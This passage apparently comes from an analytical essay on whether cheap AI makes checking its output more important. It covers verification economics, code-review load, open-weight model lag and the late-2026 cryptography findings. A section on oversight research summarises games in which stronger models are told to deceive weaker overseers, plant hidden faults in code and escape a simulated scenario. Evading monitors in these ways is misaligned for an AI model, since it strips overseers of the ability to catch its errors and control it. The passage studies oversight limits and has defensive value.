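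The kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, but people still have to confirm that it expresses what they meant. The hypothesis is that, apart from the known zeros at the negative even integers, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. A reader must check that the Lean statement matches this and that it defines the zeta function in the usual way. A statement that covered only zeros up to a certain size would be a much weaker theorem, but Lean would still accept a proof of it. The reader must also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own, since an extra axiom could assume the result. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

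For the Riemann hypothesis, people then have to read only a few lines and the definitions behind them, instead of 17 million lines. This is possible because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. Practical requirements are seldom so clear. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into collision-avoidance software that had a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed that two objects fly at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook points out that nobody would need the software if everything flew that perfectly.

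### Which work can have a certificate

A certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer with much less effort than it took to find. For example, anyone can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. Other work has only partial certificates or none.

| Work | What a computer can confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a proof in Lean | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what they meant |
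| The solution to an equation | The solution satisfies the equation | Whether the equation describes the real problem |
| A program with a formal proof | The program meets its specification | Whether the specification fits real conditions |
| A program with ordinary tests | The program passes those tests | Whether it works in cases the tests leave out |
| A set of accounts | The totals balance | Whether the entries are true and complete |
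| A contract summary | Quotations and dates match the contract | Whether it covers the clauses that matter and reads them correctly |
| Strategic advice | Little beyond the sums and the sources | Almost everything else |

Partial checks can still prevent a lot of harm. Software can look up whether each court decision cited in a legal filing exists and contains the quoted words. This check costs very little and could have caught many of the fabrications in Charlotin's database, but it would not show whether a real decision supports the lawyer's argument.

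The law firm could go further and have a model translate each contract into formal logic, then prove that the summary follows from the translation. A lawyer would still have to compare the translation with the contract. If that took an hour and checking the summary directly took ten minutes, the proof would make the check more expensive, however little the firm paid for it.

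## More output and limited human attention

Most of the law firm's contract summaries can't come with a certificate that a computer could check, so a lawyer still has to read them. The main argument that cheap AI makes checking more important starts from this need for human review. As output gets cheaper, people produce more of it, and much of the extra output needs checking, but the number of people who can check it grows slowly.

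Suppose the firm orders summaries of 1,000 purchase agreements and 4,000 leases. Checking a summary costs $40 and saves an average of $400 for an agreement or $80 for a lease. All 5,000 checks are worthwhile, but the firm's lawyers have time for only 3,000. They should check every agreement and half the leases. The firm then misses a net gain of $40 on each of the other 2,000 leases, or $80,000. If a check takes ten minutes, another hour of a lawyer's time spent on leases would save $480 and cost $240.

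A firm in this position would normally hire more lawyers until the shortage ended. The argument therefore holds only if competent checkers are scarce across the whole economy, so that firms competing for them mostly push up wages.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu turn this argument into a model. They imagine a long list of tasks and give each one two costs. The first is the cost of having an AI agent do it:

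cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

Knowledge includes both public knowledge and a firm's private data. Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate every task. The cost for a person to check the result is different:

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth is known / expert's experience

It takes milliseconds to see the result of some programming errors and years to see the result of an investment in a start-up. Experienced experts can often foresee the result, which lowers the cost of checking, but they also earn more. If an expert with twice the experience needs half the time but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

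Firms automate a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it. They can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below their verification budget, the most they will pay for a check. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Agents do the work and people check it | Agents do the work and nobody checks it |
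| Expensive to automate | People do work that others can check | People do work that nobody can afford to check |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which firms can afford to automate 40 and verify 50, including 30 that they can afford to do both for. The measurability gap is 40% minus 50%, or minus 10 percentage points, but agents still do 10 tasks that nobody checks. Now suppose computing power doubles and firms can afford to automate 80 tasks, including 45 that they can afford to verify. The gap rises to 30 points and the number of unchecked tasks to 35. Because the gap can be negative while agents do unchecked work, Catalini, Hui and Wu treat the unchecked tasks themselves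 as the source of danger.

They also expect checking to get more expensive. Experience comes from practice and fades without it, so in the long run it settles at this level:

experience = (routine work + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

Agents take over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from. If that work falls by half and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half too, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. Senior experts' corrections also become training data that helps agents take over more of the experts' own work.

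In this model, firms leave work unchecked because they bear the full cost of checking but suffer only part of the harm it prevents. The law firm's associate might skip a check for the same reason. Checking also produces tools and precedents that help competitors who did not pay for them. And if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careful sellers can't charge enough to cover their extra costs. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would give firms a reason to check more by making them bear more of the harm.

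### How much the model assumes

Much of the result follows from how the model is set up. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the cost to verify. More computing power therefore expands what agents can do without changing the limits on human checking.

The model's definitions also make it hard to count automated checking as verification. Suppose a lawyer now confirms that the dates in each summary match the contract. If software can do this reliably, the task has become measurable, and in the model, agents execute measurable work. Only the checks that software can't do still count as verification, so verification depends on people no matter how many checks software takes over. Catalini, Hui and Wu apply the same reasoning to training, calling any task that a computer can simulate perfectly "by definition, inherently automatable".

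One extension in the paper lets AI check AI at a cost that falls with computing power. But it also assumes a large penalty for errors that the AI checker shares with the AI that did the work, and under that assumption cheap AI checks mostly create false confidence. The paper does not estimate this penalty from data. Models share many errors, but how many varies greatly between tasks.

Catalini, Hui and Wu count the whole delay before it becomes clear whether an output was right as a cost of checking, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome throughout. This is also questionable, since it fits an investor better than a lawyer, who can compare a summary with a contract in ten minutes even if the termination clause won't matter for five years.

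The paper also does not fit the cost curves to data. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so the model does not show how fast unchecked work will grow or whether higher wages would attract more checkers. The model does show that the argument requires automated work to improve faster than checking, whether or not AI helps with the checking.

### Cheap ideas and cheap checks

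Cunningham allows that AI may make checking cheaper too. In the search model from Cunningham's post, a person has several ideas of unknown value and can pay to find out what each is worth. The best strategy is to inspect them one at a time, stop once one is good enough, and use the best one found.

Suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The person should stop at the value where another inspection would gain, on average, exactly what it costs:

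(1 − stopping value)² / 2 = cost of an inspection

If an inspection costs 0.02, the stopping value is 0.8. If it costs 0.005, the stopping value is 0.9. With n ideas, the average gain after paying for inspections is

average gain = stopping value − (stopping value)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)

| Number of ideas | Average gain if an inspection costs 0.02 | Average gain if it costs 0.005 | Benefit of cheaper inspection |
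|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.495 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 0.811 | 0.055 |
| Unlimited | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Cheaper inspection is worth more than three times as much to a person with five ideas as to a person with one. Extra ideas are also worth more when inspection is cheaper. Going from one idea to five raises the average gain by 0.276 at the higher inspection cost and by 0.316 at the lower one. But even an unlimited supply of free ideas can't raise the average gain above 0.8 unless inspection gets cheaper.

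When the inspection cost falls from 0.02 to 0.005, a person with five ideas inspects an average of 4.1 of them instead of 3.4, but spends about 70% less on inspection. Inspection can therefore become more common and more useful while taking up less of the budget.

Cunningham calls his models "very hasty", and this one assumes that extra ideas are as good as the first few and that inspection is never wrong. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a less favourable case. They model an AI system that generates possible discoveries, checks them, keeps those that pass and trains on what it keeps. As it uses up the easy discoveries, more of its output repeats what it already has. Genuine new results become rarer, but the checker may accept wrong ones as often as before. For each new genuine result, the number of wrong ones it accepts is roughly

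(share of output that is wrong × share of wrong results accepted) / (share of output that is new and right × share of right results accepted)

Suppose half the output is wrong, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong results and all right ones. If 10% of the output is both new and right, the checker accepts one wrong result for every 20 discoveries. If only 0.5% is new and right, it accepts one wrong result for every discovery. To get back to one for every 20, it could accept only one in 2,000 wrong results. A proof checker can meet that standard, but most other checkers can't.

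Avestimehr and colleagues also conclude that checking limits the pace of discovery when it costs much more than generating candidates. If a candidate costs $1 to generate and $4 to check, $1,000 pays for 200 candidates. If generation were free, the same money would pay for only 250.

The number of checks can also grow faster than the number of discoveries. Suppose the system's hundredth most likely result is a hundred times less likely to appear than its tenth. Finding twice as many different results then takes about four times as many candidates, all of which need checking.

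### How long people spend checking

Much of the data on how long people spend checking AI's work comes from companies that sell workplace software. Workers in Glean's survey said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reports a Workday study in which nearly 40% of the time saved went on rewriting, fact-checking and corrections.

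These surveys are weak evidence because they rely on people's own estimates and combine checking with other chores, and the vendors have products to promote. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses spend 26% of their AI time reworking output, though the headline gives the figure as 26% of the time saved. The businesses that reworked the most were also more likely to report productivity gains, so a lot of checking doesn't necessarily mean AI is a waste of time.

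The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reported much smaller time savings than Glean did. A quarter of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour that week, and 31% said one to two hours.

People can also be wrong about whether AI saved them time. The research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks, some with AI tools from early 2025 and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. In a follow-up later that year, only nine programmers returned. They took 18% less time with AI, but METR warned that they might not be typical.

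OpenAI's researchers have estimated how much of AI's speed remains after expert review. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and asked other experts to compare AI models' work with the professionals' own. On a set of 220 tasks, the professionals needed an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than a professional, but experts preferred its work only 39% of the time. If a professional reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time per task is

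4.5 + 109 + 61% × 404 = 360 minutes

Trying GPT-5 once, then reviewing the output and redoing the work if needed, is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Asking GPT-5 to try again until an attempt is good enough is 1.39 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose attempts won only 12.5% of comparisons, the single-try method took longer than working without AI.

The model's price hardly matters in this calculation. A professional's work on a task costs $361 and review costs $86, while GPT-5 costs about 76 cents. Trying GPT-5 once, reviewing the output, and redoing the task if the output isn't good enough costs about $307 on average, so making GPT-5 free would save 0.25%. A better model would help far more. If 80% of attempts were good enough, the average time would fall to 194 minutes. But as Lijo points out, even a perfect, instantaneous model could make this work at most 3.7 times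 faster unless review also got faster.

The estimate for GPT-5 is probably too pessimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a professional would redo any attempt that did not beat a human expert's, but other experts who reviewed the losing attempts rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only those, GPT-5 would make the work at least 2.2 times faster. The calculation also leaves out the time firms spend reviewing people's work. However, it ignores errors that reviewers miss, which makes GPT-5 look better. The experts rated about 3% of the losing attempts as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud.

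People can also save time by checking too little. In one experiment that Lijo re-examined, researchers chose a task they knew GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. The GPT-4 group saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. The trade-off can disappear on suitable tasks. In a writing experiment that Lijo also cites, AI cut the time by 40% and raised grades.

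Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why checking is hard in Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Unlike writers, who usually know when a draft is finished, checkers don't know whether an error remains, so they don't know when to stop. Finding an error also leads to another round of correcting and checking, and people are less likely to fix an error that needs a lot of work. Feigh adds that the experiments do not establish how much effort verification takes in general.

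### Code waiting for review

Software is a good example of output growing faster than people can check it. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code. By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-sharing website GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

The same paper gives figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking programmers' work. Among 22,000 developers, the median time in review was 441.5% longer when their organisations used AI most than when they used it least, and 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review. Because the data come from a vendor and other things may have changed between the two periods, they are weak evidence that AI caused these increases.

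*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed records from a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

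Yet developers did not reverse or fix a larger share of changes after merging them. This counts against the claim that more output needs proportionally more human attention. However, the study ended just as the company reached its target, so some faults may not have appeared by then. The company also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues do not treat the company as typical.

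Review is not falling everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that public projects on GitHub reviewed AI agents' pull requests less often than people's, but that the gap was narrowing. The agents' pull requests also merged faster in every month of the study, so more code does not always mean a longer wait to merge.

In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). About 71% of those who answered the question said their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters, such as the design and purpose of a code change, while 14% disagreed. Reviewers complained of more and larger pull requests, often from developers who took too little responsibility for the code AI had written.

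Half also said that review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed. This fits the prediction by Catalini, Hui and Wu that automation will remove chances to gain experience, but it is limited evidence because the response rate was 9% and the survey did not measure skill.

Some projects have started to ration their attention. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for.

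### When polished writing stops showing quality

Ghostty's maintainers decide whose code to read partly by who sent it. Another of Cunningham's models predicts that readers in general will do this more as AI makes polish easier to produce. In this model, a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and polish. Better authors used to produce more polished work, so a good impression was strong evidence of quality. If AI gives everyone's work the same polish, the impression is less informative and readers rely more on the author's reputation.

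This argument works only if readers' impressions include some random noise, an assumption that Cunningham's sketch leaves out. If readers perceived the sum of quality and polish exactly, and everyone's polish were identical, they could subtract the polish and know the quality. Suppose the noise varies as much as quality does. Differences in quality then explain 80% of the variation in impressions if polish always matches quality, but only 50% if polish is the same for everyone. AI could also reverse the effect by helping readers judge quality directly, so that they need reputation less.

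*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this kind of change in a real market, Freelancer.com, where people apply for short projects by naming a price and writing a proposal. Galdin and Silbert analysed about 61,000 coding jobs posted from January 2021 to July 2024, which received 2.7 million applications. They used an AI model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and clicks to estimate which applications employers had considered.

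| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications considered per job | about 12 | about 17 |
| Value of a better-tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Value of a better reputation score | $28 | $46 |

Each value is the price cut that would give an applicant the same advantage as a one-standard-deviation improvement in the proposal or the reputation score. The later values cover jobs posted after late March 2024.

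Employers considered more applications, but not nearly enough to keep up with the increase in the number they received. They also gave less weight to proposals and more to reputation, as Cunningham's model predicts. Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was a sign of effort, and applicants who made an effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among applicants who used the website's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer on their proposals tended to submit less tailored ones.

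Reputation was a poor substitute for this signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could see about applicants, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. They simulated the earlier market with proposals that carried no information. In this simulation, employers hired people in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring less able workers. The total loss to employers and workers was only about 1%.

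The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, because employers still valued a good proposal at $15. In the data, jobs were 3% less likely to lead to a hire after ChatGPT's release, and the completion rate was 1% lower. Text that was easy to generate made it harder to find the best applicants, but it did not cause many more projects to fail.

### Whether the extra output needs checking

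More output adds to checkers' work only if the extra output is worth checking, and much of it may not be. If a summary costs $10, a law firm orders only those it values at more than $10. If the price falls to $1, the firm also orders summaries it values at between $1 and $10, and errors in many of these will do little harm.

Suppose the firm adds 9,000 summaries of routine letters to its 1,000 contract summaries. Both kinds have a 5% error rate, but an error costs $100 in a letter summary and $2,000 in a contract summary. A check that catches 80% of errors then saves an average of $4 per letter summary and $80 per contract summary. If each check costs $40, the lawyers should still read only the 1,000 contract summaries, even though output has grown tenfold.

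The average loss per error has fallen from $2,000 to $290. A firm that applied this average to everything would estimate that each check saves $11.60 and would stop reading the contracts as well. Lower average stakes are a reason to check a smaller share of the output, but not to check less of the work that was already risky.

A cheap product can also do a lot of damage. An employee might ask a model for a small program that would never have been worth a programmer's time, and the program might expose customers' data.

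There is little direct evidence on whether the average stakes of AI output are falling. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the added pull requests were larger and had a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes relative to routine work, which suggests that the extra output is not mostly trivial, at least in software. The U.S. Census Bureau asked about everyday uses, such as looking for technical help and generating ideas, where people can often judge the result quickly. Neither source measures how much harm errors cause.

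### Whether AI speeds up human reviewers

AI can also save checkers time by explaining unfamiliar material or pointing out the parts that most need attention. In OpenAI's estimates, people using GPT-5 work 1.12 times as fast as people working without AI, and halving the review time would raise this to 1.32. The maximum speedup, from a perfect and instantaneous model, would double from 3.7 to 7.4 times.

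Faster checking can also improve quality. In Lijo's model, when a worker finds errors twice as fast, they check until only about half as many go undetected.

The evidence that AI speeds up reviewers in practice is mixed. Developers told Newman and colleagues that it helped them review faster and better, but those who used it for review did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. It may still have helped, because the developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to use it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that some ways of reviewing with AI agents were associated with shorter delays in two groups of projects, but that AI-assisted reviews were associated with longer delays in a third.

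*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that when one company's AI product reviewed a pull request from another company's agent, the first review came after a median of 1.2 minutes. But only about 1.6% of the agents' pull requests had this kind of review, and a person may still need to decide whether to accept the change.

The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found it most helpful when their organisation supported review and gave it enough time, and when authors and automated tools did more of the checking before a colleague saw the change. Shifting work to authors does not create more human attention, but it makes them spend some of their own on the output they produce. If an author has to spend ten minutes checking each change before submitting it, sending a colleague six more changes also takes an hour of the author's time.

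## The gap between cheap models and the most capable ones

Authors and colleagues can catch mistakes in a contract summary or a code change only if they can tell good work from bad. Some people expect that to get harder as models improve. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most capable models stay expensive, or their developers keep them from the public.
2. The most consequential work goes to those models.
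3. Cheaper models and most people are poor judges of that work.
4. Errors in it therefore escape more often and cost more when they do.

On this view, falling prices make checking easier mainly where little is at stake.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are a good guide to what will soon be cheap, because competition holds down their prices. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a closed model on public sale matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

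The lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general ability, computer security and a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking exercises and attacks on simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

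| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
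| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private questions may mean developers tune open-weight models to public questions. A law firm's contracts are also private, so the firm should expect cheap models to trail the most capable ones by more than the headline figures.

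A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its launch on Raschka's measure. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government assessment of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

All these estimates compare only models that the public can use, but the leading companies also have unreleased ones. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. If a company holds a model for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that trails the public frontier by three months trails the private frontier by six.

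AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released less than seven months later that got about as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but did worse. The best model available therefore remains expensive, and its cost has tended to rise, but the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on science questions falls 5.3-fold a year, or by about a third in 93 days.

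### Where the most consequential work goes

Buyers have good reason to send difficult work to the most capable models, but difficult work and consequential work overlap only partly. When the law firm's client buys a company, someone has to copy the seller's bank details into a payment instruction. Muse Ember could probably do that. A wrong digit could cost millions, but the work is easy to judge because anyone can compare the digits with the seller's letter in a minute.

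Cheap models can already do much of the work that used to need expensive ones. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours, and that open models reach tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed ones. In one of its figures, however, Mozilla counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for a purchase agreement.

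Cheap models can also do serious damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

There is little public data on how buyers divide their work between cheap and expensive models, so this step of the argument rests mostly on plausibility. It is most plausible for work that is both consequential and difficult, such as advice on whether to sign a complicated agreement.

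### Weaker judges of stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones that try to get past them. They had models of different abilities play four games against each other and gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. The ratings work as they do in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

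The gap here is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

They then estimated how much each rating improves with a model's general ability, which they took from a website where users compare models' answers. On that general scale, a 400-point gap means that users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. These are the estimated success rates at that gap:

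| Game | What the weaker model has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out from discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two stronger models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a stronger model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a stronger model from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

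A 51.7% success rate in the debates is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates also allow for intermediate models, with a trusted model vetting a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result.

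The games are a harsh test because the stronger models were told to deceive, whereas the law firm's model mostly makes unintentional errors. The models in the games are also old by now. When models planted faults in code, even the strongest did not win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate seems to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the games played.

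Some of the detailed results are encouraging. More capable models planted more faults that worked, but were no better at hiding them. In most of the debates, better judges reached better verdicts, but being more persuasive did not help debaters. So stronger work is not always harder to judge, and spending money on a better judge may help more than the averages suggest.

The experiments by Rajput and colleagues are closer to what a buyer faces when a model makes unintentional mistakes. In those experiments, a cheap reviewer generally missed a larger share of a more capable model's errors in mathematics. Human experts still do fairly well. The professionals in OpenAI's study could review a model's attempt in about a quarter of the time it took to do the task, though most buyers do not have an expert for every subject.

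### When a poor check is worth buying

A check is not always worth its price, even when errors are expensive, so the last step of the argument can mislead a buyer. At the 8% error rate and $20,000 loss assumed earlier for purchase agreements, unchecked errors cost the law firm an average of $1,600 per agreement, so a $400 check that catches 80% of them is well worth buying.

If the lawyer understands less of the work and catches only 20% of the errors, the same check saves $320, less than it costs. The firm should then stop buying the check, even though errors still cost $1,600 per agreement. It would do better to find a more capable checker, give the lawyer more help or not delegate the work.

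A cheap model that catches the same 20% of errors at 8 cents a review also saves $320, although false alarms reduce the savings. Falling prices make even weak models worth using as reviewers, but these models still miss most of the errors. A firm that assumes reviewed work is free of errors will be worse off than one that knows how little the review catches.

### The cryptography results of late 2026

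Two sets of findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, both involved unreleased models, and a mistaken claim in either could have done great harm. Outsiders could check far more of one than of the other because of what the finders published.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new American encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found the results. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that a computer had checked the proofs in Lean.

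Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the main result, a new attack for quantum computers, would need vastly more computation to break the current standards than the best known attacks. The panel expects someone to improve the attack and recommends continuing the move to the new standards. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets those standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

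The proof checker could not have reached that verdict, because it can confirm that an attack works as stated but not what the attack means for systems in use. Experts had to work that out, and the panel used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost. People who had not found the result, and perhaps could not have, could still judge it because they had the full argument and the tools to examine it.

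Some of Anthropic's claims came without a certificate, including its claim that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. That is useful to know, but a proof checker can't confirm that a search was thorough. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put in.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that currently protects the internet. They say the weaknesses do not affect the new standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they consulted the US government on what to disclose.

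| What an outsider might ask | Lattice results | Findings announced on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics right? | Anyone can run the proof checker | The companies and governments say so |
| Which systems do they concern? | The panel names them | The companies say only that the new standards are safe |
| How serious are they? | Any cryptographer can redo the panel's estimate | The companies and governments see no immediate threat |
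| What did the models fail to break? | Anthropic has described this but not proved it | The companies have not said |

Government statements are the main outside evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December three American agencies said the companies' discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day one of them, the National Security Agency, spoke of "a significant threat" from the discoveries together with quantum computing. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that the agency's advice surprised him and noted that the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. The two government statements may be consistent, but outsiders can't tell how much of the urgency comes from the new findings.

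Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat. This is weaker support than it sounds, because American officials had briefed the agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The public also does not know how much of the work the agency checked itself.

People outside government who know more have said little. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as saying that it was a big deal but he could not share all the details. He told people to assume that the two main families of older encryption were affected. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard from one of those families. Both accounts may be right, but outsiders cannot settle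 the question. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that governments should brief cryptographers and let them speak.

Both companies are bringing forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This would be an expensive step to take over trivial weaknesses, so it is some evidence that the weaknesses are real, though it doesn't show what they are.

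A company can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing the method, by publishing the answer to a public challenge that nobody else can break. Anyone could then confirm the answer in seconds. This works only if the attack is practical to carry out, and the statement that the public faces no immediate threat suggests that these attacks may not be. Secrecy may well be justified here, but it limits public verification much more than any lack of capable judges does. The lattice results show that outside experts can assess such work when they are allowed to see it.

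### Testing a capability before it becomes cheap

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test what their models can do in cryptography before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Cottier's general point that vetting has to come before the price falls also supports early testing. Reasoning models do better with more computing, so measuring a new model's full capability takes long, expensive runs. But a government that waits until the tests are affordable will learn about the capability when everyone else does, including people who will misuse it.

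Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) found that open models that run on a home computer matched the best models within a year. Once a model's weights are published, no one can withdraw a dangerous capability, because others can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

The cost of testing a model depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. AISI usually ran each model ten times on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At $85 a run, testing a closed model this way costs only $850 in charges, plus the wages of the people who built and ran the test.

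Ruling out rare behaviour costs far more. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. An Artificial Analysis task on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 on average. At that price, 3,000 runs cost about $80,000, and repeating them in 25 scenarios costs about $2 million. On Muse Ember 1.1, at 8 cents a run, all 25 scenarios cost $6,000. Cottier's estimate of perhaps millions of dollars a year therefore still looks reasonable for thorough tests of the best models, though an initial test costs much less.

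If the price of that level of ability fell 5.3-fold in a year, waiting a year would cut the $2 million to about $380,000. But by then, given the lags in the table of estimates, open-weight models would have had the capability for two to nine months. The evaluator would also be testing a different, cheaper model, which may behave differently even if it has the same abilities.

GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's measure of computer security as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A tester with one of those closed models might therefore have discovered the danger of the Firefox attacks half a year sooner, although an equal score does not prove that the older model could have carried out the same attacks.

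AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. It found that the lag in cyber ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to 4 to 7 months. A shorter lag means that buyers get a cheaper model sooner, but it also leaves less time to test a capability before it spreads.

Cottier's point applies to behavioural vetting, so the law firm can't use it to decide whether to read a particular summary. Unlike a government, the firm can choose to wait. If it adopts models six months after their release, other people will have found many of their faults, and the firm will probably pay less. In the meantime, it goes without the newer model's improvements.

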